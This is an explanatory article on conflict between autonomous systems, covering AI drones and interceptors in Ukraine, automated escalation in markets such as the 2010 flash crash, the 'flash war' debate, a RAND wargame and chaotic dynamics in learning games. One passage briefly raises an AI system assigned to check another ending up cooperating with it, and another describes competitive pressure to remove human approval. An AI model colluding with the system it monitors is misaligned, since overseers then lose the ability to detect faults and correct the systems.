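# How AI systems in conflict act on each other, and how their decisions can be studied

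## What is machine-to-machine conflict, and where does it already happen?

Machine-to-machine conflict is a contest in which autonomous systems on opposing sides respond to each other's actions without a person approving each move. For example, an attack drone might speed up when it detects an interceptor, and the interceptor's software might then correct its course. Programs that attack and defend computer networks can also behave this way, as can trading algorithms, whose interactions have contributed to sudden market collapses known as flash crashes. Such contests are hard to study because the outcome depends on both systems, but each side builds and tests only its own.

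Here, an autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings. It is not always clear whether an AI system counts as an agent, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when agents interact.

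A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. It can be a line of ordinary code (if the target drifts left in the camera image, turn left) or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. One way to train such a network is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Other networks learn from labelled examples or recordings. SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, trained its interceptor software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, according to Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. Developers can also make it work as an agent by connecting its output to other software so that it can choose actions.

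### Passive targets, human opponents and machines that respond

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People had launched it towards the station, and on-board software that could recognise objects such as propane tanks set the final aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. On its way to the station, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below.

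The evidence that no pilot chose the target is fairly good. The drone had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone flying a preprogrammed route would not need them either. The stronger evidence is the drone's unencrypted computer module, in which Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed which classes of object to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting, provided the findings hold up.

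This was a machine acting on a passive target, a propane tank. The people of Zaporizhzhia responded by putting up some 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to disrupt image recognition. The machine then faced human opponents, who study what the software does, guess at its weakness and change what its camera sees, so the contest moves about as fast as people can put up sheeting.

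In machine-to-machine conflict, software responds on both sides, so each system's output becomes input to the other's next action. This feedback loop can repeat many times before anyone looks at it. Such conflicts are still rarer in the real world than the phrase "AI warfare" suggests.

### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that its forces were striking targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-equipped drones. The functions it listed, as reported in UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, are mostly forms of assistance. Drones navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored maps, recognise equipment and soldiers, and stay locked on a target after losing contact with the operator. Інше ТВ's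 *Розумна зброя* (2026), which carries the same announcement, adds that a person makes the final decision on the target and the strike.

That last statement describes the usual practice, but not every case. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that the country had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

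In air defence, machines fight machines, but people still do most of the work. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) describes the normal sequence against the Shahed, a cheap propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design. A radar team spots the Shahed and a crew launches an interceptor drone. The operator then has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, close in from behind, and ram it or detonate the interceptor nearby. Fog and low cloud are a serious problem because radar can only guide the operator to the right area, and the operator needs the camera to make the final identification.

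AI has begun to take over the end of this sequence. SkyFall told Varenikova that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted hits over several months, out of thousands of interceptions. Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești* describes a newer, more automated system that Fedorov presented in June 2026. The operator selects an enemy drone on a screen and orders the attack, then the interceptor calculates its own path and locks on. The system has been tested in combat in the Kharkiv region.

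The drones being intercepted have also started to react. In April 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, reported that Shaheds were manoeuvring as interceptors approached (OBOZ.UA, *Российские "Шахеды" начали уклоняться от перехватчиков*). Russian crews control these Shaheds live, and Beskrestnov only guessed that the system relied on a camera found on one of them, so a person may well have been doing the dodging. The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, from September, gives clearer evidence of automated evasion. In it, Borys Dolyna, who commands an interceptor company, says Russia is already deploying and refining onboard systems that detect an approaching object and accelerate automatically. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, says in the same article that automated guidance software has achieved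 some successful head-on interceptions, as have human pilots.

Software for both sides of a fight between machines is therefore in use, but the reports describe each side separately. None describes an engagement in which software on both sides was reacting. In this air war, machines probably fight each other only in the last few seconds of a small minority of interceptions.

The published totals don't show what share of drones were stopped by interceptor drones. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Ukraine stopped about 83% of more than 1,900 drones, and 77% of the 1,126 jet-powered ones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Those figures come from one of the combatants, and they combine the results of aircraft, missiles, electronic jamming, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones. Piloted fighters play a significant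 role against jet-powered drones, the General Staff says in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*.

The feedback loop inside a single engagement takes seconds, but this war also has a slower one that runs through people, at a pace set by engineers, factories and budgets. After interceptors pushed the success rate against Shaheds to around 90%, Russia responded with jet-powered drones, and its launches of fast drones rose from about 450 in June to about 2,850 in August. Ukraine tested faster interceptors in July, but many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed into fields. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says in *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting 'Shahed' drones* that each side usually finds a counter to the other's new technology within weeks or months.

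### Missile defence, cyber operations and advice to commanders

Missile defence has been highly automated for decades because incoming missiles leave too little time for people to do the work. For the most part, though, the target does not respond to the defending machine. After a ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity and air resistance largely determine its path, so the defending computer predicts that path and sends an interceptor to meet it. Missiles that manoeuvre near the end are harder to predict, but a turn programmed before launch is not a response to the interceptor. People decide beforehand what the battery may shoot at, and the crew supervises.

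In cyber operations, software acts directly on other software. Malicious programs spread and defensive filters block them without anyone approving each step. In August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest final between seven autonomous programs. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copy and attack the copies its rivals were running, with no human help. In real operations, people generally still choose the victim and the purpose, and programs carry out the steps in between. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often adaptive agents now face each other, because attackers and defenders both keep their tools secret. Hammond and colleagues warn that if offensive AI improves faster than defensive AI, including at attacking other AI systems, cyber conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect.

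AI systems can affect each other even when they only advise commanders, the setting where humans seem to have the most control. Palantir, an American software company, offers planning tools built on language models. Its promotional video, which Hammond and colleagues reproduce in part, shows a chat window beside aerial footage of a tank. The US Department of Defense was evaluating language models for planning in 2023. With such tools, the model makes recommendations and an officer decides, so the machines do not fight each other directly. But if both headquarters use them, each recommendation a commander accepts leads to an event that the other side's model interprets before recommending a response. How much control the commanders have over this exchange depends on how often they reject the advice.

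### People in the loop and on the loop

Two phrases describe how much control people keep. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Speed weakens both human approval and human supervision. If an interceptor flying at 230 km/h, roughly the speed needed to catch the older Shaheds, meets a 500 km/h jet drone head-on, the two close at about 200 metres per second. If the interceptor's camera picks up the drone at one kilometre, the encounter lasts about five seconds. A person who must approve each course correction will miss. A supervisor still has the formal right to intervene, but has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and send a command within the same five seconds.

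Competition makes this worse. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems with humans in the loop, which gives each side a reason to drop human approval even if both would prefer to keep it. Jamming also weakens human control. When a drone keeps its lock after the radio link fails, the operator who chose the target can no longer supervise or call off the attack, as was the case with the Molniya over Zaporizhzhia.

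A person's presence doesn't guarantee judgement either. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew was at the controls but had very little time to decide and little information beyond that classification.

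### Predictability and understandability

Whether people can safely hand over those seconds depends on what they know about the system beforehand. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes between predictability, which is whether a system will do what people expect, and understandability, which is whether it does so for reasons people can make sense of.

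A system can have one without the other. Suppose an interceptor hits its target in 95 of 100 varied test flights, and no engineer can say which features of the image its network relies on. It is fairly predictable and poorly understood. The Zaporizhzhia drone leans the other way. Investigators who read its code could give a reason for its dive towards the petrol station, namely that propane tanks were among the objects it was built to attack, but the people who sent it presumably did not expect it to hit an apartment building. (Even this understanding is partial. A list of object classes does not explain how the network tells a tank from anything else.)

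Lawyers care about the difference between predicting an AI system's outcomes and explaining them because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written after a legal conference of US Cyber Command, is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Predictability is enough if the law requires only good test results, but not if an attacker must be able to give reasons.

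In conflict between machines, how predictable a system is depends on its opponent as well as on the system itself. The interceptor scored those 95 hits against the targets it met in testing. Against a drone that accelerates when it detects something coming, it might score 95 or 30, and examining the interceptor alone will not reveal which.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways in which interacting agents fail by asking what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

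Miscoordination is failure between agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31, although each model followed its rules correctly. A military counterpart would be two allied air defence systems that each leave the same drone to the other.

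Conflict, in this usage, is any outcome that agents with partly different goals could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. This includes a depleted fishery but excludes a contest in which one side's gain always exactly equals the other's loss, because no such improvement exists. Most wars are not contests of that kind, since enemies usually share an interest in keeping the fighting from spreading, and their machines could make it spread.

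The opposite problem is collusion, in which systems cooperate in a way that nobody else wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed. On a battlefield, collusion would mainly be a concern for safeguards, for instance if an AI system assigned to check another ended up cooperating with it.

Conflict is the only one of these failures that would disappear if every system shared the same goal, but enemies do not build systems with a shared goal. Making each system perfectly loyal to its own side, the aim of most work on military AI safety, would not prevent conflict. Hammond and colleagues state explicitly that agents that faithfully serve actors with diverging interests can still end up fighting.

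## How can two systems that follow their rules escalate together?

Two programs can push each other to an extreme that neither owner wants, even when both work exactly as designed. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, although used copies started at $35.54. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab needed a copy, followed the prices for over a week and worked out the simple rules behind them. His explanation appears in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

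Once a day, a seller called profnath reset its price for a book to 0.9983 times the price of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath moves to $99.83 and bordeebook then moves to $126.84. Each round raises both prices by about 27%, which takes a $135 book to $23.7 million in about 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

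Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy profnath's to fill an order, so its price had to cover that purchase. Neither seller had set an upper limit. Testing either program against a competitor with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem, because each program would have changed its price once and then stopped.

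### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

Eisen wrote that two sellers whose factors multiply to more than 1 are enough to cause escalation. The same condition applies to any two systems that respond to each other in proportion. Suppose side A answers each of B's actions with *a* times as much of the same thing, such as shots fired, and B answers with *b* times as much. If A opens with 10 shots, B fires 10*b* and A then fires 10*ab*. After *n* full exchanges, A fires 10(*ab*)ⁿ. The exchange grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

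If *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.95, B always answers with less than it received, but the firing still grows by 4.5% per exchange because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. It doubles in about 16 exchanges and reaches a thousand times its starting level in about 157. At ten exchanges a second, the doubling takes under two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to step in. At one exchange a day, it takes about 16 days, which gives people time to notice the trend and change the rules.

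A's engineers can measure their own multiplier precisely by feeding recorded attacks into their system, but they can't tell from the result whether the system is safe to deploy, because that also depends on B's multiplier. If B's multiplier is 0.95, the exchange grows. If it is 0.90, the product of the two multipliers is 0.99 and the exchange slowly fades. B's software determines its multiplier, and B can change that software with an update. B's engineers have even less reason to worry, because their system responds with restraint in every test.

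Faulty perception can have the same effect as an aggressive rule. If both multipliers are 0.95, the product is about 0.90 and the exchange dies out. But if each side's sensors also overcount the other's shots by 10%, each side answers with 1.045 times what it received, the product is about 1.09, and the exchange grows even though both rules are restrained.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a model of this kind for arms races between states in the 1930s. In his equations, *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries:

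d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*
d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Each country arms faster when its rival has more weapons (*k* and *l* measure how strongly) and slower when its own weapons are a heavy burden (*α* and *β*). The constants *g* and *h* represent standing grievances. The race escalates without limit if *kl* is greater than *αβ*, meaning that the two countries' responsiveness outweighs their restraint.

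The grievance terms matter even when the race is stable, because they keep it from dying out. Suppose each side in the shooting example adds one extra shot to every reply, and *a* is exactly 1. If *b* is 0.5, A's fire settles at 4 shots a round. If *b* is 0.95, it settles at 40. So two systems can stay below the threshold for runaway growth and still exchange much heavier fire than either side's designers intended.

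### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer the best-documented cases of automated systems reacting to each other at high speed, because exchanges keep records of every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already been falling all day dropped another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. They closed about 3% down. (Accounts that speak of a 9 or 10% crash include the earlier losses.)

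*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official inquiry by the regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC), traced the start of the crash to 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 9,000 in the next. Such a rule works well as long as heavy trading means that many people want to buy.

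Many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. As prices fell, these programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, and ended up holding about 200 more than at the start, according to the inquiry as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading added to the volume, and the mutual fund's program was set to sell more as volume rose.

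In the gain model, volume alone would have kept the loop growing only if each contract the program sold had set off a little over ten further trades, since 9% of eleven is about one. Rapid resale makes such a ratio possible, but buyers were also withdrawing. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the level that morning. CME Group, the exchange's owner, told regulators that sales of only 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

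How much blame the fast programs deserve is disputed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including the accounts behind each trade. In an early version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. By 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues had specified that these traders contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. The final journal version is more reserved. It reports that the fast programs' trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed, whereas that of slower market makers did, and that the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was trying to sell.

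The most useful finding for machine conflict is that the fast programs traded as they had on the three previous days. They did not malfunction or switch to a panic mode. The result was different because a very large seller was in the market with them.

Others explain the crash differently. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to worrying news from Europe and a market in which buyers were already scarce. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at the futures regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recounts this dispute in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*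 (2016) and judges that several causes probably combined. Scharre adds that competitors can exploit a trading program once they can predict it.

### What circuit breakers did

The fall in E-mini prices ended when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when filling the waiting orders would move the price beyond a preset range, which was 6 points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then reopened with an auction, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

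CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting buyers return. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides that the SEC (2010) presented to a regulators' meeting that month also date the rebound from the pause. The pause broke the chain of responses long enough for new buy orders to arrive, without changing anyone's trading rule.

It worked in only one market. Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because trading firms' internal safety limits made them hold back, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. These limits protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

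Regulators responded by proposing circuit breakers that would halt trading in any single share that moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*. Such breakers limit the damage from sudden falls but do not prevent them. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

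### Could a war escalate the same way?

Scharre's best-known worry is a flash war, a military version of the flash crash. Scharre argues that competition puts pressure on each side to drop human approval. If both sides do, programs that nobody could test against each other may interact too fast for people to follow. A stock exchange can stop trading at that point, but battlefields have no such fail-safe (CNAS, 2018). In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre placed large-scale fighting of this kind several decades away.

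Scharre also points out in the interview that commanders can give soldiers deliberately vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. In the model's terms, a soldier can change the multiplier halfway through an exchange, while a simple automated system keeps applying the same one.

The case for a flash war rests mostly on the analogy with markets, so the differences between the two matter. One difference is that a program can raise a price a million times without using anything up, while every shot uses up ammunition. If A opens with 10 shots and fires 4.5% more each turn, it will have fired 1,000 shots in total after about 39 turns. A battery with a hundred missiles would have run out long before that. Ammunition therefore limits the exchange, though the limit may be high. Scharre warns that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon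 could keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty.

Distance also slows escalation. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second takes 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres. If each side waits for the other's missile to land before replying, a full exchange takes 100 seconds and the doubling in the earlier example takes about 27 minutes. But radar can detect a launch within seconds, so most of the delay disappears if both systems are set to respond to launches instead of impacts.

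Many machine engagements also end on their own. When an interceptor meets an attack drone over Ukraine, the loop between them stops after a few seconds because the interceptor has hit or missed. Such a fight can become a wider war only if something connects one engagement to the next, and at present that is usually a commander.

Commanders and politicians do sometimes stop an escalation. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike in return, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes this case and one from February 2018 in which the two sides did escalate. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel answered with strikes near Damascus.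 The exchange continued until Russia intervened. An outside power can sometimes halt an escalation, roughly as a stock exchange halts trading, but one may not always be available, and in this case people, not machines, made the decisions to escalate.

These brakes are weakest in cyber conflict, where attack programs cost almost nothing to copy and arrive almost instantly. The flash war argument seems strongest here, as a claim about the first few seconds or minutes. It is weaker as a prediction that missile and drone exchanges will grow into a large war before any leader hears of them.

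The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, co-written by a serving US Army officer, proposes battlefield circuit breakers like those that halt trading in financial markets. A treaty would require every military AI system to calculate a measure of escalation from factors such as the number of combatants and fronts. If the measure rose too quickly, offensive systems would pause or scale back while reconnaissance continued. The paper concedes that wars, unlike markets, have no central authority to trigger a halt, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the trigger. Verification also looks like a serious problem, because inspectors can count chemical shells but a state could rewrite its software the day after they leave.

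One side could also install a breaker alone. In the earlier example, if A capped its replies at exactly what it received, its multiplier would fall from 1.1 to 1 and the product to 0.95, so the exchange would fade without a treaty. But A would have to accept firing less than it could at an enemy who may be trying to win. It would also have to guess B's multiplier correctly, since the exchange would still escalate under a cap of 1 if B's multiplier were 1.2.

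### RAND's wargame

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, tried out some of these ideas in a wargame and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Lead author Yuna Wong explained the design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). People played the countries in a future East Asia where China was dominant, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. RAND wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

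The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used these settings to show resolve. According to a move-by-move account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese players switched their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation during an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands. China only watched. It then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which made no sense to the American players.

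When the blockade failed, China began attacking shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo vessel. The United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt submarines, and China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, inflicting casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The American players said that if the game had gone on, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

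RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves better supports two slower causes. One was misunderstanding, since the Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade was meant to achieve. The other was the jump from destroying machines to killing people, which a model with constant multipliers leaves out. The Forge cites wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Milder retaliation should make escalation less likely, but it can also tempt a player to attack drones in the belief that little will follow, as China seems to have done here.

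RAND concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. But the safer arrangement left China to decide when the conflict would intensify.

This is weak evidence for a prediction about real wars. It was a single game, so different players might have produced a different outcome, and there was no comparison game without AI. No combat software ran in it, so it shows what people expect such machines to do and how they react to them. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended further games. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a design better suited to isolating causes. In early 2023, CSIS ran a series of crisis games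 as a randomised trial, varying how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players all had at least ten years of national security experience. Such players are scarce and expensive, which is one reason researchers have begun to use language models in their place.

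## Why is the outcome hard to predict even when both systems are known?

An analyst who knows both multipliers in the gain model can multiply them to tell whether an exchange will grow or fade. Knowing both systems does not always make the outcome this predictable. Two systems with short, published rules can produce a series of moves that nobody can forecast far ahead, either because the exchange is chaotic or because one system deliberately picks its moves at random. In an essay on AI agents, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that older autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. That is a fair description of one system doing its job, but not always of two systems acting on each other. Even where a forecast is possible, a ranking of how good the systems are may predict the wrong outcome.

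### How small errors spoil a forecast

A process is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Chance plays no part, so a chaotic process that starts twice from exactly the same state does the same thing both times. But nobody can measure the starting state exactly, and any error in the measurement leads to a growing error in the prediction.

An error of size *e* that grows exponentially at a rate *λ* per round reaches *e* × exp(*λt*) after *t* rounds. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and an analyst knows the starting state to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error reaches 0.1 after about 9 rounds (ln(100)/0.5). After about 14 rounds it is as large as the whole scale, and the forecast is no better than a guess.

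Better instruments don't extend the forecast much. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/0.5 rounds, or about 14, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another 14. A lower growth rate helps far more. If *λ* were 0.05, the original instruments would be enough to predict 92 rounds ahead.

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome later. Runaway growth can happen without chaos. The two Amazon sellers pushed the price of a book into the millions, but their exchange was easy to forecast, because an analyst who had the starting price wrong by 0.1% would have had every later price wrong by the same 0.1%. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) uses the weather to distinguish chaos from constant change. Everyone knows that the weather changes from day to day,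 but its sensitivity to tiny differences in today's conditions is surprising.

### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Chaos can appear between two fully known players in a children's game. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who repeat rock-paper-scissors and learn from the results. Each has a mix, meaning the frequencies with which it plays the three moves, and changes it by this rule:

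d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* × (payoff of move *i* − the player's average payoff)

Here *xᵢ* is the frequency of move *i*, and both payoffs are averages against the opponent's current mix of moves. A move that does better than the player's average becomes more common. The model assumes that the players adjust gradually, know how each move would do against the other's current mix, and never forget anything.

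In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Player A plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while B plays each move a third of the time. Against A's mix, paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for B, rock scores 0 and scissors −0.25, so B shifts from scissors towards paper. Once B plays paper often, scissors score better for A than rock does, so A shifts towards scissors, which makes rock attractive to B.

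The chase would end if both players chose each move a third of the time. That pair of mixes is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone. The learners never reach it unless they start there. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* explains that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a certain measure of distance between the players' mixes and the equilibrium stays constant. So the players circle the equilibrium forever.

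When a tie is worth nothing to either player, the players' mixes of moves circle in a regular way, and an observer could learn to extrapolate the motion. Sato and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a tie gave one player a small amount and took the same amount from the other, which kept the game zero-sum. With a tie worth 0.25 or 0.5, some starting mixes led to chaos.

The five starting points tested in the 0.5 case all had one player begin with rock at 50%, and differed in how the rest was split between paper and scissors. Play was chaotic when paper began at 1, 2, 3 or 4%, and regular when it began at 5%. In the most chaotic case, small errors doubled about every 11 units of time. Chaotic and regular starting points lie so close together that no simple threshold separates them, and nobody can say in advance which kind an arbitrary start will be.

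If the two tie payoffs don't cancel out, the players end up playing almost only rock, then almost only paper, then almost only scissors, and stay with each for longer and longer. The length of these spells grows steadily when the two payoffs add up to less than zero and varies chaotically when they add up to more than zero.

In the zero-sum game, an analyst could still predict each player's average score over a long period, which exactly equals the equilibrium average, but not the score in a particular round, which can be far from it.

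Sato and colleagues point out that a player who can extrapolate will exploit an opponent who moves in regular cycles. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because extrapolation helps in neither case.

### More moves, more players and other learning rules

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the player reduces the old score by a fraction *α*, adds what the move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves, and then plays high-scoring moves more often. A result from 100 steps ago keeps about 37% of its original weight if *α* is 0.01, and almost none if *α* is 0.1.

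Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum. It tended to cycle or become chaotic when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. In the most chaotic cases, a move could have almost no chance of being played for a long time and then suddenly become very likely. Payoffs went through calm periods broken by bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method, because the opponent's behaviour is so irregular that no realistic amount of past data would reveal a pattern.

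Learning settles even less easily when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), Sanders, Farmer and Galla calculated how much players must forget for learning to settle. When payoffs are unrelated, the ratio of forgetting (*α*) to how strongly players favour high-scoring moves (*β*) must be above √(e(*p* − 1)) in suitably scaled units, where *p* is the number of players. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. The formula assumes a very large number of possible moves. Sanders and colleagues could check it by simulation only for up to five players, and the match was rough with five because each player then had only four moves.

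A game can be unlearnable even when each player has only two options. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) found that this was often the case when a large number of players all played against each other.

All these games have random payoffs, unlike real contests, so Cheung and Piliouras sought a proof for every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, where each side has an option that is always best. Their main example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. The players use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that multiplies the weight of each option every round by a factor that depends on its payoff. Cheung and Piliouras prove that if two runs of the game start with slightly different accumulated payoffs for the players, the difference between the runs grows exponentially.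 The proof requires small learning steps and holds as long as no option becomes too rare. It also covers a family of related rules, even if each player uses a different one.

This is consistent with Galla and Farmer's finding that zero-sum games are the easiest to learn, because their learners gradually discount past payoffs and multiplicative weights does not. Sanders and colleagues show that in a two-player zero-sum game, any such memory loss is enough for learning to settle. It damps the learning by pulling each player back towards an even mix of actions. With three or more players, a little memory loss is no longer enough.

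Developers can also choose a training method that settles. Cheung and Piliouras mention modified learning rules that settle, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Its training method moves towards an approximate fixed point, and it reached third place among the strong human players on the Gravon platform. But a developer who trains a program against copies of itself controls how both sides learn, while two hostile armies have no reason to agree on a training method that settles.

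Even perfect measurement would not remove every limit. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that the rule Sato and colleagues studied can, in a suitably constructed game, simulate any computer program. No general method can therefore determine whether the learners will ever reach a given state, just as none can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result applies to specially built games and to questions with no time limit. Anyone who knows the rule, the payoffs and the exact starting point can still compute the next hundred rounds by running the learners.

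### Why a good fighter may choose at random

Suppose an attack drone can break left or right as an interceptor closes in, and the interceptor has to commit to one side. The interceptor hits 90% of the time if it commits to the correct side and 30% if it does not. A drone that always breaks left loses 90% of its encounters once the opponent notices. A drone that chooses at random with equal chances loses 60%, whichever side the interceptor picks.

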